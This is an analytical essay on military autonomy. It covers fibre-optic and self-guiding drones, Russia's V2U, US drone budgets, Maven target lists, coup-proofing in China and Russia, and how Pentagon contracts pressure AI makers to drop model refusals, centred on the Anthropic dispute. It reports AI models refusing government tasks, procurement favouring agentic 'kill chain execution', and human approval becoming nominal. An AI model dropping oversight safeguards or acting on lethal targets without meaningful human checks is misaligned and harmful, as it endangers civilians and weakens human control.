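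The idea is as old as Germany's cable-steered Goliath, but the cable is now ten or twenty kilometres long.

The fibre weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 kilometres weigh 0.7 kilograms without the spool. A small drone can lift only a few kilograms, so more fibre leaves less capacity for explosive. Carrying fibre also slows the drone, and a branch or a sharp turn can snap the fibre. An ordinary FPV costs around $500, and a ten-kilometre spool adds a few hundred dollars. Solid figures are lacking for the hit rate and for how many fibre-optic drones each side used in 2026.

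In the earlier model of a commander's choice, fibre greatly improves the link's chance of holding, and the person still chooses the target.

### Holding a target the pilot has chosen

Last-stage guidance lets a drone's software finish an attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the vehicle looks like, finds it again in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The pilot makes the last decision perhaps 10 or 20 seconds before impact, much as with a homing missile. The pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is gone, and the software may lose the vehicle behind smoke or switch to a similar one beside it.

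An earlier CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare said that such software raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This is the best-known figure for the technology, but it doesn't come from a controlled trial, and units that get new equipment first may also have better pilots. The starting figure is also lower than RUSI's estimate, which implies that 20–40 per cent of drones arrived.

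Whether guidance software pays for itself depends partly on how often the drone hits without it. In 2025 Auterion won a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 each. If a $500 drone hits 15 per cent of the time without a kit and 75 per cent with one, the kit cuts the average cost per hit from about $3,300 to $2,700. If the plain drone hits 30 per cent of the time, it costs only about $1,700 per hit, and adding the kit raises the cost. A simpler $100 module that also achieved 75 per cent would bring the cost down to $800 per hit, less than the plain drone in both cases.

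CSIS describes target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine by 2026. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication with that operator.

The step from staying locked on a target to choosing one may nevertheless be small. A drone that can outline every truck in its camera's view and wait for the pilot to pick one already has most of what it needs to pick one itself. An army could make that change with a software update that wouldn't show up in counts of drones bought.

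### Searching alone

Russia's V2U is the best-known attempt to take that step. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first saw it at an exhibition in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in the Sumy region in February 2025 (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The directorate says the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). The V2U runs on a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia processor and has only one satellite navigation module.

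Russia's V2U drone flies low and level, and may navigate by measuring its height above the ground with a laser and matching the rises and dips to a stored map. Up to 60 kilometres behind the front, its software compares its camera images with stored images of valuable equipment such as tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* gives this description, drawing partly on RUSI analysts.

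Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is very achievable, because they look unlike anything else the drone will encounter. But both armies also move soldiers and supplies in civilian vehicles, and to attack those correctly, the drone would have to see uniformed soldiers get in. The V2U fits only part of the pattern of earlier weapons such as the Captor mine, because its best targets are distinctive but it searches an area where civilians live and drive.

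It is unclear how often the V2U chooses its own targets. A pilot can also fly it by hand, through a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Wreckage is good evidence of which parts the drone contains, but weaker evidence of whether the drone or a pilot picked the target on a given flight. CSIS is inconsistent. It calls the V2U fully autonomous and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems, but it also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia has come closest. There are no solid public figures for the V2U's price, hit rate or numbers in 2026.

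Jamming has so far spread autonomy in navigation and in the last seconds of an attack much more than in the choice of target. This shows that an army can respond to a failing link without letting weapons choose their own targets. It isn't strong evidence that either army values human choice for its own sake, because fibre was cheap, available and easy to understand, and a pilot is better than software at telling a soldier's van from a farmer's. The pressure to hand over the choice of target is greatest beyond the reach of a cable, where the V2U operates.

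### Too many people for each drone

Armies have a second reason to want more autonomy, which is that remote control takes many people. This would be true even if no drone ever lost its link to its pilot. CSIS reports that a typical strike takes a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack, or three to six people for one first-person-view (FPV) drone to hit one target. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month.

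With last-stage guidance, a drone crew stays the same size but hits more targets. Suppose a crew of four flies ten drones a day. If 15 per cent hit, the crew averages 1.5 hits a day, or about 0.4 per person. If 75 per cent hit, it averages 7.5, or about 1.9 per person.

A drone that searched alone would need no pilot, and perhaps nobody to watch the sensors. Someone would still have to prepare the explosive and decide where to send the drone. If this crew of two also launched ten drones and 30 per cent hit, it would score three hits, or 1.5 per person. That is more per person than with ordinary FPVs, but less than with piloted drones that have a good guidance module. The figures are invented, but they show why an army short of soldiers should care about the hit rate as well as the size of the crew.

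One person directing many drones would save more. The US Air Force failed to make this work for Predator and Reaper because a busy drone needed its own pilot, but an FPV drone that finishes its own attack frees its pilot sooner.

Much of the remaining work is coordination. Ukraine manages its around 400 types of drone with Delta, software that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Delta now helps units avoid one another's drones, tell friend from foe, and share live video that AI analyses. Soldiers asked for these functions one at a time. CSIS contrasts this with American programmes that begin with a grand concept at headquarters and take years to reach users.

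### The American turn

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, particularly for a war in the Pacific. A new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), absorbed it in late 2025. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

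Only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department had put funding for fast-changing technology in that bill because the money would be more flexible.

The gamble seems to have failed. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported on 23 November that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress had run out of time for one. The 2027 budget was still unsettled.

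The ordinary spending bills contain much less. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. Even the larger figure is under 6 per cent of the request. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators objected to paying for lasting priorities with one-off money, not to drones. They also noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation law's defence funds almost a year after the law passed.

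As of late November, Congress had enacted only $225.9 million in funding specifically for the group. The $55 billion in press reports about a turn to autonomous warfare was the amount the Pentagon wanted.

They also overstate how much of the money would buy autonomy. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | What it would pay for |
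|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed systems | 16.85 | Machines for the air, the land, the sea surface and under water |
| Defence against drones | 14.40 | Interceptors and other protection, covering more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.53 | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | Software for machines that work together and take orders stated as aims |
| People and training | 4.32 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

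Software to coordinate the machines accounts for about 8 per cent. Less than a third would buy the machines themselves, and the document doesn't say how many would choose their own targets. It calls them autonomous systems, but its examples include one-way attack drones, which a person can steer or send to fixed coordinates. More detail is classified.

Counter-drone spending may put more weapons that select their own targets into service than spending on attack drones does. An interceptor has seconds to react and its target carries nobody, and navies accepted the automatic Phalanx gun for the same reasons. A large purchase of automatic interceptors would therefore extend an old practice, and would be weak evidence about whether officers will let a machine find and attack trucks.

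The organisational change may matter more than the money. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it established by 1 October 2027 and is seeking legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways for front-line units to work directly with the companies that build their drones. Each service will also create its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

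Hegseth also announced new military job categories so that people can make a career in autonomous warfare. Schneider and MacDonald would give these changes a lot of weight, because a command led by a four-star officer would be the kind of champion that the Navy's X-47B lacked. But drone specialists may come to prize their own skill at choosing targets, as dive-bomber pilots prized their aim. The new command could therefore entrench remote operators instead of replacing them with software.

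### Who chooses from an AI's list?

Software can also do much of the work of choosing targets without any change to the weapon. The Maven Smart System, which American forces reportedly used against Iran in 2026, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Software of this kind marks possible targets, ranks them and suggests which unit could strike them. A person approves a target before a crew or a missile attacks it. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven an official long-term programme, according to CSIS.

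Kahn and colleagues' comparison of a 20-person cell using Maven with the 2,000-person cell of 2003 suggests how little time this can leave for each target. If each cell handles 1,000 targets a day and everyone works 12 hours, the old cell could spend 24 hours of human work on each target. The new one could spend about 14 minutes, or seven each if two people must check every target. Much of the old work was copying and sorting, which software can do without any loss of judgement, but some of it meant that another person looked at the evidence.

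Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on an Iranian school had already drawn scrutiny to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The strike alone doesn't show that software proposed the school as a target, since a target list compiled by hand can also contain an old mistake.

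How well human approval guards against mistakes depends on what information the person has that the software lacks. For example, a database might still list a building as a barracks although it became a clinic last year, and the software might add it to the target list because the roof matches. An officer who has to approve the target is formally in the loop, but if they see only the label, the roof and the coordinates, they have no reason to refuse, however conscientious they are. With ten minutes and a recent photograph, they might notice the ambulances.

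An FPV pilot and an officer approving a target list are both in the loop. The pilot searches the live video and picks a vehicle, which the software then tracks. With a target list, the software picks the targets and the officer accepts or refuses them. The officer may therefore exercise less judgement than the pilot, even though a drone that flies its last 500 metres alone looks like the more autonomous weapon.

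Defenders of these systems can answer, in line with Goldfarb and Lindsay, that commanders still exercise judgement, but earlier, when they decide which kinds of target matter most, how much harm to civilians is acceptable and which places are off limits. This describes a planned attack on known air bases reasonably well, but it is a poor description of an attack on a truck that stops beside a clinic.

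Under the Pentagon's directive, software that only proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon, because an operator acts before anything fires. CSIS would extend the definition to any software capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, including a system whose approval step someone could switch off. It is unclear whether this would include software that only lists targets for a person to act on, although CSIS also says its change would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

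A more practical test would measure how often the approvers catch errors. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. An army could likewise put known wrong targets into its lists during exercises and count how many its officers reject, first with ten minutes for each target and then with one. Without such a test, an approval rate of 99 per cent could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is properly checking the targets it suggests.

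## Do China's and Russia's armed forces want the same thing?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States and its allies, whose leaders don't expect their own generals to overthrow them. The rulers of China and Russia can be less sure. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group sent an armed column most of the way to Moscow. By early 2026 five of the six officers whom Xi Jinping had appointed to China's top military body in 2022 were gone. Political scientists have drawn opposite conclusions about which weapons such rulers will want.

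### Loyalty at the price of initiative

Coup-proofing means arranging an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler. Caitlin Talmadge describes the usual methods in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). The ruler promotes officers for loyalty instead of skill, restricts realistic training, makes commanders ask permission for small decisions, and discourages units from dealing directly with one another.

Measures to prevent coups weaken an army because a coup takes much the same skills as a battle. A colonel who can move a brigade overnight on his own judgement can move it to the front or to the presidential palace. Talmadge finds that Iraqi units fought better against Iran in the 1980s after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these restrictions. North Vietnam's army fought well under a dictatorship whose leaders had little fear of a coup, so fear of a coup matters more than the type of government.

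A weapon that picks its own targets while out of contact resembles that colonel, because the ruler can't countermand it and may not know who last changed its software. A fearful ruler should therefore want weapons that are remotely controlled from headquarters.

Horowitz predicts the opposite. He wrote in 2018 that handing some military decisions to algorithms is "inherently attractive" to autocracies because they don't trust their people. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that loyalists could instead run large robotic units from central command posts. An article in War on the Rocks adds that autonomous weapons won't disobey orders or be swayed by humanitarian concerns.

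The argument is most persuasive for repression at home. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant) draws on forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which dictators faced mass protests, and concludes that the army ultimately decides whether the regime survives. Surveillance software doesn't remove this dependence. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that somebody still has to act on what the cameras show, and that the regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Armed machines might remove the dependence, since a leader who had them, Roff argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), would no longer have to keep "fickle humans" content with money and status.

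But Horowitz's loyalists at their command posts could equally be using remote control. A reader's reply to Roff similarly argued that riot-control robots that need human operators would still help a dictator, because a few armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators in one place. Suppose a regime holds a city with 10,000 soldiers. If 500 operators in two guarded buildings could do the same work, the ruler would have 9,500 fewer people to worry about. Autonomous machines might need only 50 technicians, but that is just 450 fewer people, and a single technician with access to the software might turn the whole force against the ruler. The same concentration of power is why some people fear that AI could help a small group seize a government. Fear of mutiny is therefore a good reason to buy uncrewed weapons, but a much weaker reason to let them choose their own targets.

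### What Chinese officers write

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, which demands its absolute loyalty. Political commissars, who enforce the party's ideology, have the same authority as the commanders who direct the fighting. The analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this arrangement may slow decisions that AI would otherwise speed up.

Chinese strategists are preparing for what they call "intelligentized" war, in which AI automates operations and supports decisions, but they don't generally want AI to take command. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that most Chinese writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Many of these writers seemed to draw on the Maoist teaching that people, not weapons,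 decide wars. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises an article in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, that described having a person in the loop as an intermediate stage and predicted that command systems would move to having a person on the loop.

This combination fits neither prediction well. The writers want firm human authority at the top, which matches the first prediction, but they accept a good deal of machine choice at the bottom, where one might expect a nervous ruler to forbid it.

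Chinese experts also worry about many of the same failures as American officers. Many fear that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, attack friendly forces or start a war, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An earlier CSET report, *Harnessed Lightning*, found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons. Those concerns would make sense in any army, whether or not its ruler feared a coup.

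Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for key phrases. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the share making this point hardly changed. PLA Daily has repeated a settled position more often because it has published more articles about AI in command.

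The articles argue, as American officers do, that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They use operational language, such as references to commanders and the battlefield, well over 20 times as often as the language of party control. Lim warns against taking the argument at face value, because the newspaper is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and officers who defend the commander's authority are also defending their own standing. The two predictions are about what Xi wants, which may differ from what the army is willing to print.

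### What China is trying to buy

Chinese purchasing documents give some idea of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support software, which gathers information and proposes plans or targets. The researchers say the PLA sees this software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. In *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), they go further and write that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command.

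A ruler can distrust officers because they are incompetent or because they are disloyal, and only disloyalty is relevant to coup-proofing. The three researchers mostly attribute the distrust to inexperience, since the PLA has fought no major war for decades. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, does raise disloyalty, but as a possible reason for China's leaders to seek AI command systems if high-level corruption continues.

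The software fits the first prediction as well as it fits Horowitz's. A system that shows headquarters every unit's position and recommends its next move lets headquarters give more of the orders. It replaces the judgement of mid-level officers and gives the person at the top more power. But Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's habit of sending decisions upwards may keep it from making good use of such tools.

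One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 320 kilometres. An operator who gave each aircraft ten seconds of attention would need more than 13 minutes to get through them all, so the aircraft would have to fly themselves nearly all the time. It is unclear from the request whether they would also choose what to attack.

The purges may undermine the software meant to make up for them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the army with much operational experience. That left the Central Military Commission with two members, Xi himself and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim argues that frightened officers will report what their superiors want to hear, leaving planning software to work from false reports. Suppose ten brigades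 have 60 working vehicles each but report 90. A program using those reports would show that the army can carry out an operation that needs 800 vehicles, although only 600 work. Software that uses radar or camera data is much less vulnerable to false reports. If Xi noticed the difference, he would have a reason to trust software for finding ships before software for planning campaigns.

The military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The PLA is also developing swarms of drones that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. A parade doesn't show what the weapons' software can do, and Kania (2020) warned in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that it is hard to judge how sophisticated the weapons advertised as "autonomous" are. China's Israeli-made Harpy munitions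 and its torpedo mine are clearer cases of autonomy, but armed forces with no fear of coups have bought the same kinds of weapon.

### Russia's position and its practice

Russia set out its official view unusually explicitly in a 2025 submission to the United Nations. It accepts that people must control weapons that use AI, but says each state should choose how, including "by means other than direct control". The means it accepts include reliable design, testing, trained operators, and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. It holds the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use responsible for the result. By this standard, an officer who marked a box on a map and launched a munition to search for targets inside it could count as exercising control.

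Russia's position is close to the American one, since the Pentagon's directive also relies on testing and limits instead of approval for each attack. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) groups both countries as "traditionalists" who think existing law is enough. But the American directive sets a standard of human judgement, while Russia rejects shared standards such as "meaningful human control" and even "predictability", arguing that they have no basis in law.

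The submission also says that AI weapons can reduce harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state, or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". This could mean that Moscow wants weapons without scruples, as Horowitz's argument implies. The phrase could equally refer to hatred that leads an operator to attack civilians, since the passage is about compliance with the laws of war. The sentence is too ambiguous to be strong evidence for either reading.

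Russia's defence ministry has described its own work more cautiously than the country's diplomats might require. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that the ministry's guiding approach to developing uncrewed systems was to keep a human in the loop. In December 2025 the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, presented AI as a way to help commanders at all levels make better decisions (TASS, *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*, 2025). Russia has also spent many years trying to build an automated command system for its forces and weapons (CSIS, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*).

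The Soviet Union automated command further than most states, in a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz says most agree that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. A highly centralised state was thus willing to let a machine transfer launch authority, but only to human officers and only once the central leadership was presumed dead.

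In Ukraine, Russian forces mostly use weapons that people steer or aim. The Uran-9 robot depended on its operators because nothing better was available. The V2U drone is the main exception. Ukraine's military intelligence described a way for a pilot to fly it too. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication parts an operator would need.

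The V2U is weak evidence that autocrats buy autonomous weapons because they fear their soldiers. Jamming is a sufficient explanation, since the drone flies where pilots lose their links. Russia has also found people willing to carry out brutal orders. The Lieber Institute article describes Russian pilots hunting civilians with fibre-optic drones, which gave them a clear picture and full power to abort. It reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. A regime whose operators will do this doesn't need autonomous weapons to get around refusals, at least against foreigners. Soldiers may be less willing to fire on crowds in Moscow, but the war provides no evidence about that.

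Russian drone development doesn't fit the description of a fearful, centralised army either. Bondar finds that new designs start outside the formal defence industry and that the state expands production after they prove themselves in battle. The state may rely on outside designers more out of necessity than because it values initiative. *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the defence ministry's research institutes have a staffing problem and that the ministry is unlikely to develop AI weapons effectively by itself.

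### Telling the predictions apart

The public record suggests that both militaries, much like the American military, want people to hold authority at the top and machines to do more of the work below. Russia has been more willing to define human control loosely, and China seems more eager to use software in place of its officers' judgement. Neither difference clearly comes from fear of a coup.

This conclusion rests on very little evidence. Chinese censors approve what the PLA Daily prints, Russian diplomats write with negotiations in mind, and much of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected exclude classified projects and include no major weapons systems. They are also no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Nobody has published a survey of Chinese or Russian officers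 like the surveys of American officers.

Where autonomous weapons are deployed first would be better evidence of why rulers want them. If rulers want them because soldiers might mutiny, the weapons should go early to the forces that guard the capital and put down protests, where jamming is rare and loyalty matters most. If the reason is jamming, they should appear at the front, as the V2U did. It would also help to know what a weapon does when it loses contact. A ruler who wants central control would probably have it return or shut down, while one who trusts the machine more than the officer would probably let it continue. Another useful clue would be whether a captain in the field can switch on the autonomous mode or only headquarters can.

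Comparing autocracies with one another would be more informative than comparing them with democracies. Horowitz notes that, unlike other dictatorships, Leninist states such as China tend not to set rival forces against each other, and he expects them to be even more drawn to centralising control through machines. If he is right, China should buy more autonomy than a dictatorship that has similar technology and enemies but protects itself with rival armies. Most of the requests in the CSET collection predate the purges of 2025 and 2026, so a later collection could show whether the PLA began asking for different machines after it lost its senior commanders.

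## How does military purchasing select an AI model's dispositions?

An army that orders a missile can specify how it should behave and pay a contractor to build it that way. But companies train general-purpose AI models mainly for civilian customers, and armed forces buy them more or less finished. Each model comes with dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how it behaves, such as complying, refusing, taking initiative or reporting doubt. A model refuses when it declines a user's request because of its training or its maker's policy.

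A military buyer can influence an AI model's dispositions without designing the model. It can choose models that already behave as it wants, or lead suppliers to change their models to win contracts. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where a lawsuit has exposed negotiations that would normally stay private.

### Stated requirements

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers (Department of War, 2026, as the Pentagon now calls itself). It also rules out models with "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the rules an AI company makes its customers accept. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models.

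The strategy doesn't define objectivity. A benchmark for it might test only for political slant, or it might also reward a model for admitting doubt, since "I can't tell from this photograph" can be a truthful answer.

Speed is another main criterion. Hegseth wants suppliers' latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave quite as people intend. Moving this fast will probably make models less predictable to the officers who use them. Officers learn how a model fails partly by using it, and if a supplier replaces its model every three months, they have only about three months to learn each one. This is a surprising choice for a military, which usually values predictability, but much of the strategy concerns office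 work, where unexpected behaviour does less harm than in an air strike. One of its projects gives AI models to all three million military and civilian staff.

The strategy also favours AI that takes initiative. Two of its seven leading projects develop AI agents, and one of these covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent that stopped to ask about every step would be of little use for that work.

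President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, also defines the qualities it requires of military AI. Under its definitions, a system is controllable if people can monitor and correct it, which favours models that accept being stopped. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to suit their goals. Steerability goes further than controllability because a model's internal behaviour includes whatever values its maker trained into it. A model with a refusal that the government couldn't change would be less steerable.

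These qualities include reliability and robustness, but not predictability. A system that performs reliably under many conditions is usually easier to predict, but the earlier example of two target-recognition programs showed that a more reliable system can be less predictable.

The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. The government therefore wants to be able to stop a model but doesn't want the maker to be able to do so without permission. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only pays lip service to civil liberties.

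### Contract terms

Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI then need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. In practice, the government's lawyers decide what is lawful, and the supplier gives up its right to set narrower limits.

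A contract may forbid a task that the model would readily perform, and a model may refuse a task that the contract allows. For example, if an officer asks how to destroy a bridge, the model's civilian training may lead it to treat the request as terrorism. An "any lawful use" clause directly removes only contractual limits, but it probably also pressures suppliers to reduce refusals, since they could expect complaints if their models refused lawful tasks.

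Little is public about the terms that other companies accepted. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, but it gives no terms. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put the Grok models on classified and unclassified networks, but gives no terms either. Since the strategy requires the clause in every AI contract, most of these companies have probably accepted it or something close to it.

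OpenAI may have kept some limits. When it announced a deal with the Pentagon in late February, the two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", but it is unclear what the layer does. If it blocks some requests, OpenAI kept a technical limit, whereas its rival Anthropic had insisted on contractual ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the layer was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business.

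### Excluding a supplier

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

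That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the company set these limits because it knew how the models fail, not to second-guess how the military conducts its operations.

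Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

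Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and that it had asked for a role in approving operations. He also complained that the company had made hostile statements to the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. Government lawyers later added that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect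 "its moral and policy judgments".

The Pentagon has a serious argument, even if one dislikes how it acted. Elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than a company, are accountable for military operations. An officer who relies on a model also needs to know beforehand that it will do a lawful task, and may have no time to find another model if it refuses.

On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The evidence showed that the company could not see, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of the company as the only basis for the designation. Judge Rita Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, so the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The designation also did not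 meet the requirements of the law the Pentagon had used, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its view. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

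The two courts applied different laws and also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit ruling matters more to how purchasing selects dispositions, because the majority counted a model's trained refusals among the reasons for treating its maker as a security risk. But the evidence about refusals is weaker than the ruling suggests. The two limits that started the dispute existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusal incident that the government cited most in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

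On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

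Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so the lawsuits are about how severely it can punish one. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic feared that the government's actions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. If that was right, the punishment was at least twenty times as large as the lost contract. Other companies that could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer might still give in to avoid a punishment that large.

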